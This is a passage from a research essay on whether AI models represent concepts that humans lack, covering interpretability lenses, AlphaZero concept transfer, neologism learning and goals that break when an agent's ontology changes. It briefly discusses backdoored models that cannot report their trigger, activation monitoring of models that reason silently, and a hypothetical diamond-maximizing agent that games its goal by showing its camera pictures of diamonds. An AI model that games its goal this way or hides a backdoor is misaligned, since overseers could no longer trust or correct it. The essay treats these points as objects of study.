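Multiplying an activation by J roughly estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's own last step converts this estimate into a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

The averaging separates a concept from what the model is doing with it in a particular prompt. Suppose ten prompts each ask a different question about France. In each one, a small push in a certain direction raises the score of "France" by 1 and the score of that question's answer, such as "Paris" or "euro", by 3. Averaged over all ten prompts, "France" gains 1 and each answer gains 0.3, so the direction counts as the one for "France".

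The lists can include steps the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 such questions.

Only about 25 of these word-linked directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. To compare these directions with the rest of the activations, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each result into a part made from 16 word-linked directions, which typically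 accounted for 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder.

They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice with a different one, using one of the two parts at a time and at the same strength. The new choice reached the model's top five answers on 59% of trials with the word-linked part and 5% with the remainder.

The lens picks directions for their effect on words, so we'd expect them to influence which word the model produces. It is more surprising that the other 93% has so little influence. The model's reasoning also depended mostly on the word-linked part. On 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the word-linked directions.

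### What is in the rest?

At least 90% of the variance lies outside the lens's word-linked directions, and natural language autoencoders fail to reconstruct 20–40% of it. Either unexplained part might contain non-human concepts, but its size is not evidence that it does.

The lens has directions only for single tokens. It splits the concept of a prompt injection (an instruction planted in text to hijack a model) into "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two words belong together. A concept that takes a whole phrase to express may not show up at all. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related, so someone who sees "dog", "man" and "bites" can't tell who bites whom.

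Some of what the lens leaves out is ordinary. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the same passage. The model had evidently used the category both times. Similarly, it could break lines at the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens, but numbers appeared when it had to report the width. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with sparse autoencoder features and found that the features outside the word-linked directions were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping.

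The variance that descriptions fail to recover may be equally mundane. Variance measures how much the numbers change, regardless of whether the changes matter. In a recording of a quiet voice in a noisy room, most of the variance comes from the noise. An activation might also carry details of a long text that don't fit into a description of under 500 tokens. The scores were still rising slowly with more training, so part of the gap is due to the autoencoders themselves.

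The two methods also give very different figures for how much can be put into words. Descriptions recover well over half of the variance, while word-linked directions hold at most a tenth. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and layers, and a reconstructor can fill in details missing from the description. It still suggests that much of what lies outside the word-linked directions can be described, even if the model isn't about to output it.

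Conversely, a model may be unable to report something that people would easily understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a planted trigger that switches on some hidden behaviour. Such a model might be unable to say what its trigger is, even if the trigger is an ordinary phrase that other methods can detect.

At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues can see no connection between the lens's top words. They don't know whether these lists are noise, a concept with no one-word name, or something real that they failed to recognise. Work on an improved lens suggests that noise is part of the problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text corrupt the average that the lens uses. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor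 results. In preliminary tests, it found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### Finding a representation without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues want to look for non-human concepts directly. They call the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses M. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to human concepts, and X is what remains:

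X = M \ H

They call the members of X xeno-representations. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas doesn't qualify. Anybody can understand what a mermaid is, for example, because they already know about women and fish.

The definition covers both unnamed concepts that people could learn and inexpressible ones that they could not. A concept could therefore move from X to H if somebody coins a word for it and others learn to use it. That makes X a poor measure of how alien a model is, since it depends on what people currently know.

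The proposal relies on a distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation if they can say where it is, when it is active and what happens when they change it. Interpreting it means saying what it represents. Researchers could identify a representation without being able to interpret it, much as astronomers in 1967 could locate and time the radio pulses from pulsars but didn't know what was producing them.

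A candidate for X should meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself remains stable.

The first two criteria resemble the combination of probing and intervention that researchers already use for human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues add two sensible precautions. Researchers should compare the effect with that of a random direction, because any large enough disturbance will change a model's behaviour. They should also test the effect on new data, because a search through enough features and outcomes will turn up a few striking coincidences.

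The third criterion is the weakest because it depends on current methods failing, which they may do for ordinary reasons. For years, researchers had no coherent account of the cat-and-car unit, which may simply respond to a V shape. A sparse autoencoder can also split one concept among several features, or merge two concepts into one feature, and the resulting features may be impossible to label. A structure that meets all three criteria would therefore be worth studying further, but researchers would still have to find out whether people can learn to recognise what it responds to.

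Nobody has yet reported a structure that clearly passes. Pierucci and colleagues describe their own examples as hypothetical. One is the point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They acknowledge that any two lists of numbers have a midpoint, so this one would matter only if the model did something consistent with it. Another is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. They suggest that "expectation violation" would only roughly describe what these have in common. But people often start learning a concept from a rough description, so this example might not stay in X for long.

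### Are there more distinctions than descriptions?

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the descriptions people could give. They start with Z, the set of all states that some part of the model could be in. Any property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so a property is a subset of Z. The set of all properties is the power set of Z, written 𝒫(Z).

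People communicate in finite strings of symbols, which can be words, formulas or computer code. If D is the set of properties that some finite string describes, D can't be larger than the set of whole numbers, ℕ, because one can list all the strings in order, starting with the shortest:

|D| ≤ |ℕ|

If Z is infinite, a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor says that it has more subsets than members:

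|𝒫(Z)| > |Z| ≥ |ℕ|

Therefore D leaves something out:

𝒫(Z) \ D ≠ ∅

We can prove this by listing the properties in D as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and pairing each with a different state, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. We then define a new property that z₁ has exactly when it lacks P₁, z₂ has exactly when it lacks P₂, and so on. This property differs from every property in D, so D doesn't contain it.

The mathematics is correct, but the argument is about arbitrary sets of states, so it also applies to a mercury thermometer. If the mercury can stand at any height within a range, there are infinitely many possible heights, and some sets of heights have no finite description. This doesn't show that the thermometer has concepts beyond human understanding, since it registers only temperature. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most sets of states are not representations, and that only experiments can show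 whether trained models use representations that people can't interpret.

Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of possible states. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and any of them can be described by listing the states that have it. Ten units that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties, but 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state, are enough to specify any property. Pierucci and colleagues also concede this, but argue that many of these descriptions would be too long for people to use. With a hundred units, for example, specifying a property this way would take about 10³⁰ answers.

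But a property that a network actually computes has a much shorter description, because the network is a finite program. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Those weights, plus a short instruction such as "the states in which this unit's output is above 3", completely describe the property. So everything such a model represents is in D, and the argument gives no reason to think that X has any members.

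A model can have a finite description without people being able to understand everything in it. Sixteen gigabytes of weights are a finite description, but nobody could learn a concept by reading them. People can understand a feature only if it has a description short enough to hold in mind and use. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge this limit when they allow that some concepts may be too big for human memory. We can't determine by counting infinite sets whether any model has reached it.

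### Who will do the searching?

Finding out would take a patient, open-ended search, and the teams with the best access to the largest models are moving away from that kind of work. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was no longer focusing mainly on a full account of how networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

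One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Researchers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning have to read its activations. The team has made more progress in translating activations into text than in explaining the whole mechanism. It already uses these translation tools to monitor models but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

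This is a reasonable choice if people can already name the most urgent dangers, such as deception. But it leaves the sampling problem unsolved, because tools that produce words work best on concepts that already have words. Outside researchers could do some of the searching. The 2–4% of cases that Cammarata could not explain in Qwen3-32B would be a good place to start, since anyone with enough computing power can download the model, find those units and test what they do.

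## Can people learn concepts that a machine found first?

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so its network is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted candidate concepts from the network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

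### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues had looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people had already labelled. Schut and colleagues wanted to start without labels, so they used AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen line with those along worse lines from the same position. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one, they looked for a list of weights v such that

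v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Many lists of weights can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and subtracting the worse line's activations from the chosen line's at three successive steps gives (1, 0, −2), (1, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) then give 1, 1 and 2, all positive, so the first number alone may track whatever the plan increases. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

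The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, so it would score about 61% of the points against the weaker one. Concepts that matter in these positions are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.

Most of the candidates were useless, and many applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each candidate, they collected positions whose best line fitted the weights. The student was an early checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of the positions and was tested on the rest. Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

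The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's own games, and then from the same number of directions for human games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of those that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

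A concept therefore counts as novel if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A plan that players know well but rarely get to use could also count as novel. The study was unlikely to find a concept that people couldn't learn, because the first filter keeps only concepts that a network can learn from a small set of examples.

### What the grandmasters learned

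All four grandmasters had won world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first chose a move in four positions per concept, then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

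| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(For the last score, the published table has 7 of 15, but the gain of six percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

Together, the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. Even so, chance alone would not often produce a gain this large.

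The bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games between the two tests, as the comparison students did. Without such a group, the improvement might come from practice, easier puzzles in the second test, or players noticing that the test rewards surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention the last possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

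In one example of what there was to learn, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of nine points for six. Without the pawn move, White would be losing.

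Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. A blogger on Lichess, a chess website, suspects that people often spot the relevant concept in a position but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. If so, the grandmasters may already have had AlphaZero's concepts but lacked its ability to calculate. This is a serious objection to calling the concepts new, but it doesn't easily explain the players' improvement on new puzzles, since a short lesson can hardly have made a world champion better at calculating.

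Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the positions for this concept have in common. They think AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles. The players may therefore have learned when to use ideas they already had. That would be a complex concept without a name, which people can learn without acquiring a new primitive.

### Teaching a model a new word

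Schut and colleagues could teach their concepts through puzzles, without naming them, because chess players are used to learning that way. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried adding new words to a language model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

A language model turns each token it reads into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The researchers added one token and trained only its embedding, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Each training example was a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap. It came with two replies, one that showed the concept and one typical of the model. Training made the first kind of reply more likely, so the token got its meaning entirely from the replies that followed it.

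They tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, with seven simple concepts such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. Their measure was

share of the gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training replies − usual score)

For the concept of single-sentence answers, Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences and the training replies averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, shortening replies to about two sentences. New words closed an average of 92% of the gap across the seven concepts, but the word for long answers closed only 36%.

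The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. For the word trained on wrong answers, it gave the meaning as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had never seen a description of the word. A model can easily make up a definition, so they tested the definitions by putting each one into the prompt in place of its word and measuring the replies again, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Definitions based on a twelve-question questionnaire closed 83% of the gap on average. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had turned Gemma's answers into the final definitions, and it may have picked up patterns in them that Gemma never described.

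Single-word synonyms did worse. Even the best one for each concept closed only 39% of the gap on average. Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the embeddings' starting values. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Gemma produced the strangest synonym, "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies fell from 37 to 4. When asked for a "lack" tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed the main ingredients and added "Repeat." Hewitt notes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

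The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not expect it to mean brevity. But the concept itself is familiar. Anybody can understand a terse answer, and a reader who has seen the tiramisu recipe can predict roughly what a "lack" answer to another question would look like. The example also shows a weakness of plug-in evaluation, which tests whether a definition works on a model. A definition could pass even if people learn nothing from it, much as a natural language autoencoder can reconstruct an activation from a description that is uninformative to people.

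One test came closer to using a concept that has no human name. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples. This shows that a word can pass a concept from one model to another. But people can already define this concept, and they would still struggle to recognise an example of it.

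### Do people need new words for machine concepts?

In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words to understand AI, partly because familiar words hide differences between human and machine concepts. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own label, to remind people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

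Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description might replace any new word. They reply that somebody who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to say much about houses. This is a good argument for names as a form of chunking, but a name only helps a person who understands what it stands for. Hewitt and colleagues accept this too, and suggest choosing concepts just beyond what a person already knows.

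Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models teach people through conversation, working out what each person knows and adapting their explanations. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that finds a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduces a concept under a made-up name, and sets puzzles aimed at that gap. The player can ask why a different move fails, which the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study could not do.

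The chess tutor is hypothetical, though it sounds like a better way to teach than a set of puzzles. It would also be hard to evaluate, because each learner's questions would shape the explanation, so two people would never get the same lesson. Kim and colleagues add that the method depends on a cooperative model. A student taught by a persuasive but mistaken model might learn a clear concept that the model doesn't use. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare the explanation with the model's activations or test it on new cases.

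### When a missing concept makes others conflict

A learner may first need a reason to think that a concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues call the warning sign concept frustration. If a relation counts as positive when two concepts rise together and negative when they are opposed, three concepts are frustrated if

relation(A, B) × relation(A, C) × relation(B, C) < 0

In their example of the diver and the two poles, all three relations are negative, so the product is too.

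They also tried this outside their simulations, on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative feeling are opposed in the headlines, but both rise with the intensity of feeling. The researchers trained one model to detect sarcasm using only positive and negative feeling, and a second that also used intensity. They compared each model's concepts with the same set of autoencoder features. Positive and negative feeling were more frustrated in the model that lacked intensity. The same thing happened when they left out one wing feature from a model that tells gulls from terns.

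Adding the missing concept therefore changed how the model represented the concepts it already had, which resembles how Carey's pupils separated weight from density. The evidence is thin, because both results are barely significant (p = 0.0488, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The three relations also don't really contradict each other, since some headlines can be strongly positive and others strongly negative, so frustration marks a place where a simple expectation fails. As in the simulations, the researchers already understood the missing concept.

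### Are there new ideas in AI's proofs?

People might also learn concepts from machines in mathematics, because a proof can introduce a new definition that others then use. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list some of the results from 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, starting a dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed.

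In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed that every step is valid.

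Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. It doesn't identify which steps contain an idea. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it exceeded 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

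The proof may contain new concepts, or it may use known ones with great skill. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If Buzzard was right, nobody could tell at that point whether the proof contained new concepts. Its length doesn't show which is the case either, since a long proof might apply familiar methods to a huge number of cases or might contain a powerful new definition.

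De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so they don't think AI has proved the hypothesis. This seems wrong, because people now know the hypothesis is true and didn't before. But they are right that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why, and only understanding would give mathematicians whatever new concepts the proof contains.

Terence Tao wants mathematicians to put more effort into digesting proofs. The last stage is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". This work could produce new concepts even if the machine never used them. Suppose an argument of 1,000 lines appears 500 times with small variations. A mathematician who finds the general statement behind it can prove that once and cite it in one line each time, which reduces 500,000 lines to about 1,500. The general statement may need a new definition,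 and the person who digested the proof would then deserve as much credit for that definition as the machine.

### Is any concept beyond human understanding?

A trained reader should be able to follow each step of the Lean proof. But reading the whole proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than sixteen years, and the reader would forget the beginning long before reaching the end. Whether this is a limit on human understanding depends on what kind of limit one means.

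In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues for a strict limit on what people can grasp. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can understand, and monkeys to things that people can, so people are probably closed to some things too. McGinn's proposed example of a property closed to people is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People observe their experiences through introspection and brains through the senses. Neither shows them both, so neither gives them a concept that connects the two. Fodor took a similar view of human limits in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), consistent with his claim that learning adds no expressive power.

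Rule and Piantadosi hold that concepts are computations and that people can carry out any computation. If they are right, people can in principle learn any concept, and the comparison with monkeys is much weaker, because monkeys can't write down a procedure and follow it.

But a person can carry out a computation without having the concept. A language model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it reads. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish the first token after about 2,500 years. They would then have the model's result but no idea what the numbers represented. A concept is something a person can use in many thoughts, and nobody could use this computation in any. Universality therefore doesn't refute McGinn, who was writing about what people can grasp, but it gives him more reason to explain what grasping requires beyond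 computing.

Whether people can learn a concept that a machine found first probably depends largely on whether it has a description short enough to hold in mind. Suppose there are 1,000 numbered tiles. One category contains every tile whose number is divisible by 7, and another contains tiles chosen by a coin toss for each. People can learn the first category and apply it to tile 1,001. For the second, they would have to look up each tile in a list, which would not help them classify tile 1,001.

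A network might use a category that lies between these two. For example, a rule might add up 500 small, weighted pieces of evidence and correctly predict which patients will respond to a drug. Unlike the coin tosses, this rule works for new patients, so it has captured something real. A doctor could understand each piece of evidence and check the sum with a calculator, but couldn't keep the whole rule in mind or tell at a glance what would follow if one part changed. If the evidence falls into groups, such as signs of poor kidney function, chunking would help and the doctor might eventually learn the concept. Otherwise, there may be no shorter version to learn.

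Rules like this are better candidates for inexpressible concepts than anything in McGinn's argument, because researchers could look for them. They could find the shortest description that still predicts what the network does, then test whether people can learn to use it. Although one success would show that a concept can be learned, a failure could always be due to the teaching. The grandmasters did worse on two of AlphaZero's concepts after studying them, but they had limited time and could not ask questions, and Schut and colleagues think that more time might have led to deeper insights.

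## Does a goal keep its meaning when the learner's concepts change?

Anyone who gives a machine a goal has to state it in concepts the machine has at the time. If the machine later describes the world differently, the goal may refer to something else, or to nothing. Alignment researchers usually illustrate this problem with the example of an agent that makes diamonds, because diamonds seem much easier to define than happiness or justice.

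### Diamonds without atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asks how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond has a clear physical definition as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

A longer treatment, *Ontology identification*, imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about what is inside them. Their agent's model of the world is a list of atoms. A carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can then write the goal as

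amount of diamond = number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects

Later, the agent learns about nuclei and quantum fields. If it switches to a model without type-6 objects, the formula gives zero for every possible future, so the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. This is an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its ontology (the kinds of objects and relations it uses to describe the world) and its goal doesn't fit the new one.

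If an agent could consider only worlds made of atoms, its simplest explanation for the new experiments would be a giant computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

People would just say that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and offers no general formula for it. The step is difficult partly because the new definition has to cover cases that didn't come up under the old one. Carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and slowly decays into nitrogen. The programmers never said whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Similarly, once people know that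 minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have only some of those parts.

If programmers tried to avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent sees, the agent could satisfy it by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. Telling the agent to ask its programmers whenever it is unsure helps only if it can still identify them, and its definition of a programmer might also have depended on carbon atoms.

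The problem can arise without a revolution in physics. A learning system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about them, and a goal tied to the old representation would then be disconnected from the one the system uses.

Today's language models can describe both kinds of physics and explain why a nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. But people made that revision long ago and wrote about it at length, so a model's success with it is weak evidence about how a system would handle a revision nobody has made yet.

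### Translating a goal from one ontology to another

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a systematic way to translate a goal. De Blanc treats each ontology as a finite set of states the world could be in, with tables that give the probable result of each action and the probable observation in each state. The old goal assigns a utility U to every old state. A mapping φ then gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The utility of a new state s is the average

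U(s) = sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × U(o)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second mapping, from old states to new ones. The agent can predict the result of an action directly in the new model. It can also translate its situation into the old model, predict the result there, and translate the result back. De Blanc's program adjusts both mappings to make the two predictions agree as closely as possible, for every action and in both directions. It does the same for observations.

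In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, and the program produces this mapping:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
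| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right-hand cell gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, as most people would expect.

The mapping is less convincing for other goals. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, which is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, cell 3 is two steps from the left end, but cell 4 is one step from the right end. The mapping gives cell 4 a utility of 1 and cell 3 about 0.5, so in effect it treats the distance from the right end as more important. The programmer may have meant the opposite. De Blanc's method can't take the programmer's reasons for the goal into account because it computes φ from the two models alone.

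The search's results are also somewhat arbitrary, since it found several solutions that small changes couldn't improve, and the published mapping is the best of ten runs. When a state that starts in the middle cell is translated to the other model and back, it returns to the middle only 28% of the time. It ends up in each neighbouring cell about 36% of the time, so de Blanc's description of the round trip as nearly perfect doesn't hold for the middle cell.

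De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also needs both models as explicit tables, which nobody has for a large neural network.

### Does the world determine which concepts are useful?

Translation would be much easier if different minds settled on roughly the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2021 that they do, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's hypothesis makes three claims:

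- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting things far away.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought.
- A wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

If this is right, it is good news for alignment, because people care about things like trees and other people, not about quantum states. The diamond agent could have attached its goal to a general category of diamond, which would survive a change in its theory of what diamonds are made of. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth points out that when people learned from microscopes that wood is made of cells, they didn't conclude that they had been wrong about trees and had been looking at "cell-trees" all along.

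### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such a translation must exist. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. One example is the bias of a coin, meaning its probability of landing heads. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

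1. **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, the first batch of tosses tells you nothing more about the second.
2. **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent from either batch alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are the two batches and Λ is the latent, the conditions are

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately.

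The bias meets the first condition exactly and the second approximately, since 1,000 tosses reveal it to within about three percentage points. A cruder latent, whether heads or tails came up more often, is also approximately redundant, because either batch nearly always gives the same answer. But it isn't a mediator. If you know only that heads came up more often, the coin might land heads 55% or 95% of the time, and seeing the first batch would help you predict the second.

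According to the theorem, any latent that mediates determines any redundant latent, so the bias should determine which side came up more often. Wentworth and Lorell calculated how closely this holds if every bias is initially equally likely. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within twice that amount, or about 0.12 bits.

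Now suppose Alice thinks in terms of bias, while Bob thinks in terms of the coin's shape and how its weight is distributed. They make the same predictions about the tosses, and Bob's latent also explains everything the two batches have in common. Each batch reveals the bias, so the bias is part of what the batches have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. Some function therefore turns Bob's latent into Alice's, whatever concepts Bob uses. If Bob's latent is natural too, another function turns Alice's latent into Bob's.

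Conversely, the theorem shows that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either batch itself as a latent, because once you know all of one batch's results, that batch provides no further information about the other. Alice's concept is recoverable in both cases only if each batch reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations and divide them into the same parts, and if Bob's latent accounts for all the dependence between those parts. A natural latent may not exist. Even if one does, the theorem puts no limit on how hard it is to compute the function that translates between the agents, so Bob's concepts might determine Alice's only through a calculation that nobody could carry out.

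Diamonds might pass the test. Either half of a stone is enough to show that the stone is diamond, and its being diamond explains why both halves are equally hard. Theories of physics with and without atoms can predict the same hardness, so the newer theory should still contain the information needed to pick out diamonds. But the result depends on what the agents measure. A rough hardness test would group carbon-14 diamonds with ordinary ones, while a Geiger counter would separate them, so someone still has to choose which measurements matter.

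Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a foothold, not a full theory. They write in *The Plan - 2025 Update* that the mathematics explains which information a mind needs to pass along but explains much less about how the mind represents it. They now work mainly on finding the next foothold. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results but criticised the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

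*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) accepts the theorem but disputes the wider hypothesis. It argues that physics doesn't dictate a single way to summarise even a gas, and that theories at different scales don't fit neatly together. Temperature, for example, has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. This seems to support Wentworth's view as much as it weakens it, because a goal to keep a room at 20 °C could survive large changes in microphysical theory.

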